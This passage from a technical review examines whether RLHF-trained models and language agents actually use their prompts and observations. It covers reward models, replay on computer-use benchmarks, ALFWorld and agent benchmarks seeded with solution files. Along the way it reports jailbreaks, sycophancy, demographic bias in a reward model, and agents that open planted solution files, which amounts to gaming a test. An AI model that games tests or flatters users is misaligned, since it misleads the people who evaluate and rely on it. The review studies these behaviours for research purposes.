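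### What neglecting the prompt would look like

The proof about fixed action sequences still holds for any single prompt, so some fixed answer scores at least as well as any way of choosing among answers. If only reward matters, a table that stores one such answer per prompt is therefore an optimal policy.

The cost of ignoring the prompt altogether is the counterpart of the value of feedback:

value of the prompt = average over x of [max r(x, y)] − max of [average over x of r(x, y)],

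where x is a prompt, y is an answer, and both maxima are over answers. With 1,000 arithmetic questions that all have different answers, one fixed reply is right once in 1,000 times, so the value of the prompt is 0.999 out of 1. The value is zero only if some answer earns the top score for every prompt. That would happen if the reward had the form g(y) + c(x), where g rates the answer alone and c shifts every answer to a prompt by the same amount. So RLHF encourages complete blindness only if the reward model is itself blind to how well an answer suits its prompt.

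The lookup table is a more realistic worry. Identifying one of 15,600 maths questions takes about 14 bits, and storing a short final answer for each would take less than 100 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a model with billions of parameters. As with memorised game levels, only new questions would show the difference between lookup and real problem-solving.

More varied prompts make the table less useful, but still possible. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that the bound on generalisation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features, so thousands of near-identical prompts might not help much.

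A model could also ignore just one part of the prompt. If every training prompt states the same rules, the model can learn to follow them without using that part of the prompt. The agents in the coloured-signal maze similarly forgot a signal that their own routine had made redundant.

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model drifts away from the version that existed before training. The objective is

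J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ],

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best policy under this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Even if the reward model ignored the prompt completely, this policy would still depend on it through π₀.

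Suppose the original model is 1,000 times as likely to write a relevant answer as a stock answer, but the stock answer gets 1 more point of reward. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, the extra point multiplies the stock answer's odds by about 7, so the relevant answer is still 135 times as likely. If β is 0.1, the extra point multiplies those odds by about 22,000, and the stock answer becomes 22 times as likely as the relevant one. The penalty keeps the model using the prompt only if β is large enough relative to the reward differences.

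Some developers leave the penalty out. Samineni and colleagues cite several papers in which the penalty had little effect on performance, because algorithms such as PPO already clip each update to keep it small. But clipping limits the change from the previous version of the model, not from the original one, so many small updates could still add up. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on answers it wrote itself, which is a more general safeguard. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes earlier measurements in which models tuned this way stayed closer to their starting point than models trained on supplied answers. At that starting point, a language model has already learned to continue whatever text it receives, whereas an Atari agent starts with random weights and has not learned to use the screen.

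### Reward models that barely use the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain how a reward model can learn to neglect the prompt. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(preferred answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δr)), where Δr = r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected).

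Training widens the gap Δr. Each pair of answers normally appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can tell the training examples apart by the answers alone, just as an agent trained on a single game level doesn't need its screen. Crude features can also be enough for high accuracy. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

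Mao and colleagues tested a reward model called QRM-Llama3-8B on two datasets from its own training. When they replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset, the gaps between preferred and rejected answers stayed centred on their original values. Their remedy divides each gap into a part that depends only on the answers and a part that also depends on the prompt. To find the answers-only part, Δr₂, they search for the number that satisfies

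average over x of [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δr(x) − Δr₂))) ] = ½,

so that what remains favours neither answer when averaged over the prompts that could have produced them. Training first on pairs where Δr₂ is small improved the reward model's accuracy and the language models trained with it.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that judge solutions to maths problems. An outcome reward model judges the whole solution, and a process reward model judges each step. A solver model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. They then repeated the selection after removing the question from the reward model's input or replacing it with another problem's question. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

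| Solver and reward model | No selection | Question shown | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, process model, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, outcome model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, process model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models still delivered between 71% and 81% of the benefit of selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models check whether a solution is coherent and put little weight on understanding the problem. But giving them the wrong question eliminated the whole benefit for the Llama solver, so they cannot have been ignoring the question. Swapping the question tests whether the reward model uses it, whereas removing it tests whether the task requires it, and a worked solution often restates enough of the problem to make the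 question redundant. In a separate test, changing only the numbers in the question shifted the scores more than removing the question did, especially on simple word problems.

Newer tests measure how precisely reward models match answers to prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored answers under their own prompts and under four others picked at random. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) set a harder test. For each task, it collected four answers in different styles, then added four prompts, each making a different answer the best. For instance, a terse, formal answer was best when the prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a casual one was best when it asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would choose the same answer all four times and be right once.

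| Reward model | Own prompt scores above four random prompts | Picks the answer that suits the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without using the prompt | 20% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 49% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 39% |

These reward models reliably detect when an answer belongs to a different conversation, but they are often wrong about which relevant answer a user wanted. The best of the 24 that Zhou and Li tested was right 49.27% of the time. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so some of the errors may come from prompts that don't clearly single out one answer.

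This also explains the result for QRM. Both answers in a training pair address the same prompt, so replacing it with a random prompt makes both irrelevant and lowers both scores. Subtracting one score from the other largely cancels the drop and leaves the difference in general quality. A language model that gave every user the same answer would not benefit from this cancellation, because its answer would compete with relevant ones. Current reward models therefore give a language model a good incentive to stay on topic, but a weaker one to attend to what a particular user asked for.

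### Less varied answers are not blind answers

After RLHF, a model's answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. *The One-Word Census* (2026) summarises Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) as having established that RLHF improves generalisation and reduces the diversity of outputs. The Census itself found that the answers of 105 language models converge. It also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models can't be random on request, and that reward models favour the most common answers.

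The loss of variety follows from the objective, because a model gains nothing by spreading probability over several answers unless they are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument about reinforcement learning in general. The KL penalty only weakens the effect. If the original model is equally likely to write two answers and one earns 0.2 more reward, then with a penalty coefficient β of 0.05 the trained model should write that one about 98% of the time.

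Whether this amounts to ignoring the prompt depends on what varies. The mutual information between prompt and answer is

I(prompt; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | prompt),

where H(answer) is the variety of answers across all prompts, and H(answer | prompt) is the average variety within one prompt, both in bits. Suppose 1,000 equally likely prompts each have eight equally likely answers, none of them shared. The answers contain about 13 bits of variety in total and 3 within each prompt, so about 10 bits depend on the prompt. If training leaves one answer per prompt, the total falls to 10 bits and the variety within each prompt to zero. The answers are far less diverse, but they still carry 10 bits about the prompt. In the opposite case, known as template collapse, answers vary from sample to sample but hardly depend on the input.

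Like reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can reduce output diversity. SFT trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through the same three training stages. SFT removed 62% of the original diversity in the version that reasons before answering and 38% in the other. The paper attributes the larger loss to the similarity of the example answers, which came from two teacher models, and not to overlapping prompts. On a story-writing task, the reasoning version's output became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. Tasks with one dominant solution lost the most diversity, which is harmless if that solution is correct.

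### Gains from random rewards and from a single question

In 2025, several experiments with RLVR raised the possibility that models were recalling answers instead of working them out. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open-weight models trained for mathematics, improved substantially even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated three versions of the experiment. The first gave each answer a reward of 1 with 50% probability, whether or not it was right. The second rewarded only wrong answers, and the third rewarded answers that matched the most common answer among the model's own samples when that answer was wrong.

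These experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one question and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If rewards are assigned by coin flip, the advantage of every answer averages zero. The rewards then contain no information about which answers are correct, so any ability that improves must already be present in the model.

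*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination, meaning Qwen's earlier training data included the test questions. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and attributes the model's switch from reasoning to recall to specific layers of the network. But it treats as leaked any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to solve the question would show the same change, so this assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

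*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. Its experiments used training data presumed to be new to Qwen2.5-Math, since none of the datasets is among the model's listed sources. It reports that, under random rewards, clipping the updates mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. A model that already leans towards good answers could score better if its entropy fell. The two explanations are compatible, because lower entropy would also make the model recall memorised answers more reliably. Using unseen training questions also doesn't rule out that the model had already seen the test questions.

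Even if the contamination account is right, this case is very different from the Bowling network. The model has to read the question to recognise it, and it stored the answer during its original training, before any reinforcement learning. RLVR would only have made memorised answers easier to retrieve.

Training on a single question is closer to the Atari situation, because every episode starts the same way and one memorised answer earns full reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters this way, and its score on MATH500, a test of 500 other problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Learning to recite one answer would not have improved its score on other problems, so the training must have strengthened something more general, such as a habit of reasoning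 in steps or of presenting the answer in the required format. Because the model comes from the same family, recall may also account for some of the gain.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise where imitation memorises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with RL on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Chu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters using SFT, then continued with either PPO or more SFT. The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are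 the share of correct steps, all under the new rule.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The SFT results are probably the clearest case here of a language model ignoring an observation. Every training example contained the same rule, so the model could fit the examples without reading the rule. After training, it no longer followed a different rule when given one.

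Reinforcement learning also used a single rule, so its reward gave the model no more incentive to read the rule. The most likely explanation for the better result is that learning from its own answers changed the model less, so it kept an ability it already had. PPO and DQN differed in a similar way in the coloured-signal maze, where both agents earned full reward but only one forgot the signal. But the gains on the card game were only 3 to 3.5 percentage points. The reinforcement learner could also revise its answers after feedback from a checking program, so it practised responding to observations in a way that a single-turn model does not.

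Later work attributes much of the difference to training data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues' training examples contained no long chains of reasoning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on 12 kinds of task outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had generated eight solutions per problem. When SFT received the same number of solutions, about 138,000 including 98,000 with wrong final answers, it generalised about as well as reinforcement learning, and with the best mixture of sources it generalised better.

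Adding more solutions helped partly because it brought in rare methods. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods in the solutions and counted 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of these, and models trained on them used the rare methods to solve more of the new tasks. Variety in the solutions therefore helped in much the way that extra levels in a game do.

This weakens the claim that SFT inevitably memorises, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. In the best mixture, 90% of the solutions came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the scores also seem to measure format as much as reasoning. After SFT on solutions from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing among ten options would score about 10%. A score that low suggests the model often failed to give its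 answer in the expected format.

Samineni and colleagues found that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own answers, with a program marking each as right or wrong, worked about as well as GRPO on two reasoning benchmarks. They also argue that the two methods are mathematically equivalent under the usual assumptions. If so, training a model on its own varied attempts does more than the reward signal to protect it from memorising.

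### Jailbreaks and flattery

Some well-known failures of language models, such as jailbreaks, have a different cause. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it has learned to refuse. A model that ignored its prompts would be immune, because no wording could affect it. If a model has learned to refuse only familiar phrasings of a harmful request, its behavior partly resembles lookup, and a new phrasing works like an unseen game level. But this failure comes from a limited range of training prompts, not from the deterministic way in which tokens join the text.

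Flattery, or *sycophancy*, also depends on reading the prompt, since a model can't agree with a user's opinion without first detecting it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* groups sycophancy with length as features that distort a reward model's scores. But a reward model that favours long answers does so whatever the prompt, so a language model can exploit it by writing more, without using the prompt at all. A reward model that gave more weight to the prompt might therefore reduce padding while making flattery worse.

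*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) documents a related problem in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that is among the best at matching answers to prompts. When the researchers changed only a demographic detail in the prompt and kept the answer identical, the reward was systematically higher if the prompt described the user as white or male. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a shift that applied equally to every answer would cancel out. But the reward model also gave a bonus to answers written for the version of the prompt it was scoring. That bonus doesn't cancel, so it trains the language model to give different answers to different demographic groups.

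## Tests that change or hide what a language agent sees

A language agent that works over many turns resembles an Atari player more closely than a model answering a single prompt does, because each action brings a new observation, such as terminal output, a screenshot or a line of game text. Researchers can also reset the agent's environment, and GRPO training repeatedly starts the agent from the same state.

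Some language agents are open-loop by design. Li and colleagues give the example of HuggingGPT, which plans a whole sequence of tool calls from the user's request and doesn't revise the plan when results come back. Most current agents can react at every turn, but researchers have to change or hide what the agents see to find out whether they do.

### Replaying recorded runs on a computer

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a frontier model's successful runs, then wrote a script of about one megabyte that replays the clicks and keystrokes without taking any input from the screen.

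| Benchmark | Recorded model | Model's success | Blind replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 phone tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks, varied) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

Replay can beat the model it copies because it needs only one success per task. If the model completes a task with probability p, the chance of recording at least one success in k attempts is

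1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In a deterministic environment, a recording of the actions from a successful attempt works every time it is replayed. If a model completes a task 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing such a recording. Averaged over tasks, this chance is pass@k, a common measure that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model's pass@k on a fixed, deterministic benchmark is therefore also the expected score of a script that replays these recordings without using observations.

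D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to keep agents from succeeding by blind replay. It varies the data stored in each app, the visual theme and the opening screen, which gives more than 3.2 million combinations. Blind replay still works for tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place, but it fails at almost every task that depends on the stored data.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the correct sequence of actions. That conclusion is too strong as a description of the models, because Claude Opus 4.6 had no recording to follow and may have found each sequence by studying the screen.

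The formula also assumes that the environment repeats itself exactly. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes OSWorld and several other agent benchmarks as partly random, because web pages change between runs and online services give varying responses. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), Bang, Park and colleagues collected successful runs by five agents on OSWorld and a Windows benchmark, then replayed each sequence of actions three times. About 64% of the sequences succeeded all three times, which would imply a success rate of about 86% per replay if replays failed independently.

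On OSWorld the share was about 70% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On the Windows benchmark it was 85% for Claude and 47% for GPT-5.4. These figures apparently count starting points within runs, so long runs weigh more than short ones. Bang and colleagues had also removed some sources of variation by waiting ten seconds after each action and leaving out tasks that needed a proxy server or Google Drive. Computer-use environments are therefore repeatable enough for memorised actions to help, but less repeatable than an Atari emulator. This may help explain why blind replay gained only half a point on OSWorld.

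Replay is useful for repeated tasks, such as filling in the same form every week. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) stores successful runs and reruns them on request. Its tests changed the screen resolution between the first and second runs, so the old click positions no longer worked. The system matched a stored picture of each button against the current screen, and used the language model when it couldn't find a match. It completed between 87% and 93% of 159 tasks, depending on the model. With GPT-5.5 it used a median of about 20,000 tokens per task, compared with 586,000 for a system that gave the model its old run as an example and let it plan afresh. Most of the reduction comes from reusing the old sequence of actions instead of planning a new one, but the system still needs the current screen to locate each click.

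### A search routine that solves ALFWorld

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household chores, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. The best open models trained on it complete about 90% of the tasks. In November 2026, Chen and Chen asked in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* how much an agent needs to observe to do this well.

A script called Patrol counts how often each type of object turned up in each type of container in the training games, and searches the containers in order of frequency. It opens any that are closed and checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it carries out a fixed routine for the type of task, such as take, clean and place.

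Patrol solved all 134 games in the unseen test set, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of 140 games in the other test set. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solved 90.3% of the unseen games, even though it can read parts of the game's state that are hidden from players.

Patrol isn't open-loop in the narrow sense, because its next action depends on whether it has found the object, although Chen and Chen call the game "solvable open-loop". A script whose only input was the time, like the clock-only StarCraft agents, couldn't determine at which stop to pick up the bowl.

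Patrol's search works because ALFWorld puts objects in similar places from one scene to the next. Patrol relies on determinism after the search, when it takes, cleans and places the object without checking that each step worked. Chen and Chen tested this reliance by making each of these actions fail 30% of the time, with the reply "Nothing happens." Patrol's success rate fell to 33.6%. When they added a rule to repeat any action that got this reply, Patrol solved every game again and needed fewer than two extra steps on average.

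Patrol doesn't need the description of the room. At every step, trained agents also receive a list of the actions that the game will accept, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on it only if that bowl is in cabinet 4. A version of Patrol that read only this list also solved all 134 games. Its success rate fell to 18.7% when Chen and Chen added false "take" actions for the object at every container. The list of available actions also revealed information in StarCraft. Chen and Chen cite a 2021 finding by Yao and colleagues that an agent for text games did as well with scrambled observations as with real ones, provided it received the valid actions.

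### What the trained agents read

Chen and Chen then ran six models through a set of tests they call LOOKOUT. Two were ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the other four had been trained further on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. The best of these was trained with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also assigns credit to individual steps. The table gives success on the 134 unseen games.

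| Model | Normal game | Observations emptied | Misleading action list | Both | Actions fail 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no further training | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 1.5B, PPO | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% | 41.8% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% |
| 7B, no further training | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% | 10.4% |
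| 7B, GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% |

The larger GiGPO model scored 74.6% with its observations emptied, but it still received an accurate action list, so it could tell where the bowl was. When Chen and Chen also made the list misleading, its success fell to 23.9%. The model evidently used both the observations and the list, and could manage with either. Even then it wasn't playing blind, because the misleading list still included the true actions among the false ones.

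No model solved a single game when the list was removed altogether. The larger GiGPO model, for example, tried to go to "coffee table 1" when the game accepts only "coffeetable 1". The list supplies the vocabulary as well as the state, so this failure isn't evidence about perception.

To see what drives individual decisions, Chen and Chen also edited the input at 1,376 fixed points in the expert's games. Each edit changed what the agent ought to do next. They might add the missing bowl to the description of a cabinet, for instance, or make a closed cabinet appear open and empty. They defined responsiveness as

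R = σ [π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input)],

where π is the probability that the agent chooses action A. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. If an agent takes the bowl 90% of the time when it is there and 20% of the time after the researchers delete it, its responsiveness to that edit is 0.7. An agent that ignores the edit scores 0.

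The larger GiGPO model averaged 0.50 for edits to the observation alone, 0.25 for edits to the list alone, and 0.69 when both changed. The smaller GiGPO model relied more on the list, with 0.24 for the observation and 0.44 for the list. Without further training, the 7B model scored only 0.32 when both changed, so reinforcement learning roughly doubled its response to the state of the game. However, a model that seldom picks the right action has less room to show a change. Adding an irrelevant object or reordering the description should not affect the model's actions, and these edits altered the larger GiGPO model's actions about as much as sampling again did.

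Messages that an action had failed were the exception. Chen and Chen replaced the game's reply to a successful action with "Nothing happens." and changed the action list to match. The agent should then have repeated the action, but the larger GiGPO model's responsiveness was 0.03. In full games with unreliable actions, it immediately repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of those games, because it responded to the failure later, when the action list lacked the action it would have taken next. The delay added an average of 7.4 steps per game.

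Of the study's results, this one probably owes the most to determinism. In the ordinary game, a listed action always works, and the game displays "Nothing happens." after a command it can't carry out. Repeating that command would achieve nothing, so training never rewards a retry. Chen and Chen acknowledge that the agents may do badly because they have never encountered such failures, and suggest training one on unreliable games as a comparison. But the untrained 7B model scored 0.01, so reinforcement learning didn't create the problem. The GRPO model scored 0.30, so training on the standard game doesn't always leave an agent indifferent to failure.

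In a terminal, repeating a failed command is more often a mistake. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) measures how often agents repeat the identical command after an error on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The base model did so after 40.5% of errors. The rate was 55.5% after fine-tuning on actions alone, and 0.9% after training on observations and then actions, followed by reinforcement learning. Some repeats are sensible, such as checking again whether a server has started, but such cases are very unlikely to account for a rate of 40%. Whether repetition suggests that an agent is ignoring its observations therefore depends on the environment.

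In a last test, Chen and Chen added a hint about the object's location to the task. The larger GiGPO model went to the named place first in every unseen game. True hints raised its success to 99.3%, and false ones lowered it to 64.9%. One wasted stop should matter little in a game with a limit of 50 steps, so the agent probably had trouble resuming its search. An agent that simply replayed a learned route would have ignored the hint. (Other researchers test attention to the instructions by replacing the task description with a placeholder.)

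All six models are small by current standards, and each played every game once. The results are good evidence that an agent can succeed on ALFWorld without observing closely, but they are weak evidence about larger agents.

### Solutions left in plain sight

A language agent can read the information it looks for and still overlook information it didn't expect. In April 2026, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and in SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use commands to handle emails, notes and other everyday tasks, the researchers added a command whose help text said it "returns the complete solution to this task".

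They then counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's observations and how often the agent opened, ran or called it. The table gives both as shares of all attempts.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: seen, used | GLM-4.7: seen, used | Command A, fine-tuned: seen, used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81%, 37% | 79%, 50% | 80%, 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98%, 17% | 53%, 6% | 94%, 15% |
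| AppWorld | 98%, 0.5% | 100%, 0.3% | 91%, 6.3% |

The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, but by only 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench Verified.

Another possible explanation is that a well-behaved agent might leave a file called "solution" alone because using it would be cheating. To look for signs of this in the agents' written reasoning, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify every attempt in which the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, based on the three turns after each sighting. The classifier found no case in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 rejected the solution as a trap or as untrustworthy. The reasoning included a stated preference for the agent's own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, more than 96% contained no mention of the solution.

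Other checks also suggest that scruples do not explain why the model left the solution unused. When gpt-oss-120b used more reasoning on Terminal-Bench, the share of attempts in which it used the solution rose from 11% to 37%. A model with scruples might be expected to use it less after thinking longer. A general reminder to reflect on its observations, inserted when the solution first appeared, raised the share to 53%. When the task told the model to find and run the solution file, it did so 95% of the time.

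That last figure shows that the agent could use the solution. It doesn't show whether the agent would have thought this improper without the instruction to run the file, since the instruction also gave permission. The reasoning traces are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive because a model may not write down why it leaves something alone. On Terminal-Bench, in 45% of the attempts in which gpt-oss-120b saw the solution but didn't use it, it mentioned the solution and moved on without explanation. In some of those attempts, it may have thought that using the solution was improper without saying so.

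Engländer and colleagues also renamed the file to README.md, an innocent-looking name that agents routinely open. Use stayed at about 37%. This is evidence against restraint, because an agent has no reason to avoid a README. But an agent that skips the README doesn't know it contains a solution, which weakens the comparison. Overall, inattention explains the results better than restraint does, especially on SWE-Bench Verified.

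Engländer and colleagues go too far when they call current agents "open-loop sequence generators". The agents neglected information that they hadn't asked for, but gpt-oss-120b still fixed 46% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified when no solutions were planted. It had to explore the code first, so it couldn't have done that with a sequence of actions fixed in advance.

That neglect doesn't always lower scores on the original tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files improved their success and made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. An agent with a reliable routine can succeed while investigating less, as long as the tasks suit the routine. On Terminal-Bench, however, telling gpt-oss-120b to investigate every file it found increased its use of planted solutions and also raised its success on the original tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%.

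### Similar tests on stronger models

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents take part in online psychology experiments through a web browser. To check whether the agents used what they saw, the researchers repeated four of the ten tasks without screenshots. The agents' overall scores fell by between 31% and 53%, and the drop was statistically significant on three tasks. The agents therefore relied on the images, but they still received the page's text and a list of its buttons, so, as in ALFWorld, the test removed only some of what they could observe.

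Agents can also trust their observations too much. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) changes only the results that tools return, keeping the prompt, the tools and the permitted actions the same. Misleading results, which would not have affected an agent that ignored its tools, harmed the performance of agents searching for answers to factual questions.

A test with Chinese chess shows why everything else needs to be held fixed. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) gave 12 models endgames in which they could force checkmate. In the normal version, a model received an updated board after every move. In the restricted version, it saw the board only once and had to work out the position from the moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 22.1% in the normal version to 14.0% in the restricted one, and GPT-5.5's fell from 9.0% to 3.4%.

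The restricted version also used a different prompt. Chai and colleagues therefore retested each model on positions it had solved before, keeping the prompt the same but removing the board updates and the extra commands.

| Model | Board updates and extra commands | Neither, same prompt | Full restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% | 38.1% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3% | 41.7% | 20.0% |

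Most of the drop therefore came from the prompt and other differences between the versions. The opening position and the list of moves determine where every piece stands, so a model that can keep track of the pieces loses no information when the picture is removed. The small remaining effect thus doesn't mean that the models ignored the board.

Changing a fact avoids this difficulty, because the agent can't reconstruct the new fact from what it already knows. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers edited patients' records and checked whether six frontier models changed their answers accordingly. In one version, the models had to fetch the record section by section. They made between seven and eight requests per case on average and retrieved much the same information, but the best model scored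 0.273 out of 1 for its response to the edits, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.050. Five of the six did better this way than when the whole record was in the prompt. A low score could mean that a model overlooked the change, or that it saw the change but misjudged its medical importance.

Bang and colleagues tested whether computer-use agents could recover from a situation the agents hadn't planned for. They replayed a successful run up to a chosen point, took one or two wrong actions, and let the agent continue. The agent passed if it returned to the earlier state, so that the rest of the recorded actions still completed the task. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seldom did this unprompted, and EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, did it less than 1% of the time. Telling the agents to go back and showing them the screen to restore raised success by an average of about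 18 percentage points.

An agent that noticed the error and finished the task another way would still fail this test, so the test can understate how much attention agents pay to what they see. Some individual cases are clearer evidence of inattention. In one, a terminal window covered the word processor after an imperfect recovery, and the agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the font menu were still open.

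## How training weakens a language agent's dependence on its input, and what restores it

In ALFWorld, reinforcement learning made a small model respond more strongly to the state of the game. But several papers from 2026 followed language agents during training and found that parts of the input gradually lost their influence, in one case before the agent's success rate began to fall.

### Reasoning that would fit any prompt

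An agent that reasons in writing before it acts can produce text that sounds relevant but would suit almost any situation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse. They studied it mainly by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them.

Developers often monitor training by tracking entropy, which here measures how varied the agent's reasoning is. Wang and colleagues split this variety into two parts:

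H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

X is everything in the model's context before it starts to reason, including its instructions, earlier actions and observations. Z is the reasoning it then writes. As with prompts and answers in single-turn RLHF, the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z), has two parts. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the part that depends on the input, and H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the input is fixed.

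Suppose an agent faces 64 equally likely puzzles (X) and has 16 equally likely lines of reasoning (Z) for each. If no two puzzles share a line of reasoning, H(Z) is 10 bits, of which 6 depend on the puzzle and 4 come from random sampling. If every puzzle gets the same 16 lines, the mutual information between puzzle and reasoning drops from 6 bits to zero, but H(Z | X) is still 4 bits, so a developer who tracks only the variety within each prompt would not detect the difference.

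Mutual information is too hard to compute directly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test. They take a batch of prompts and the reasoning the model wrote for each, then compute how likely the model was to write each piece of reasoning after each prompt. The score is the share of pieces that were most likely after the prompt they were written for. With 64 prompts, random guessing would score 1.56%, and fully collapsed reasoning would score no higher.

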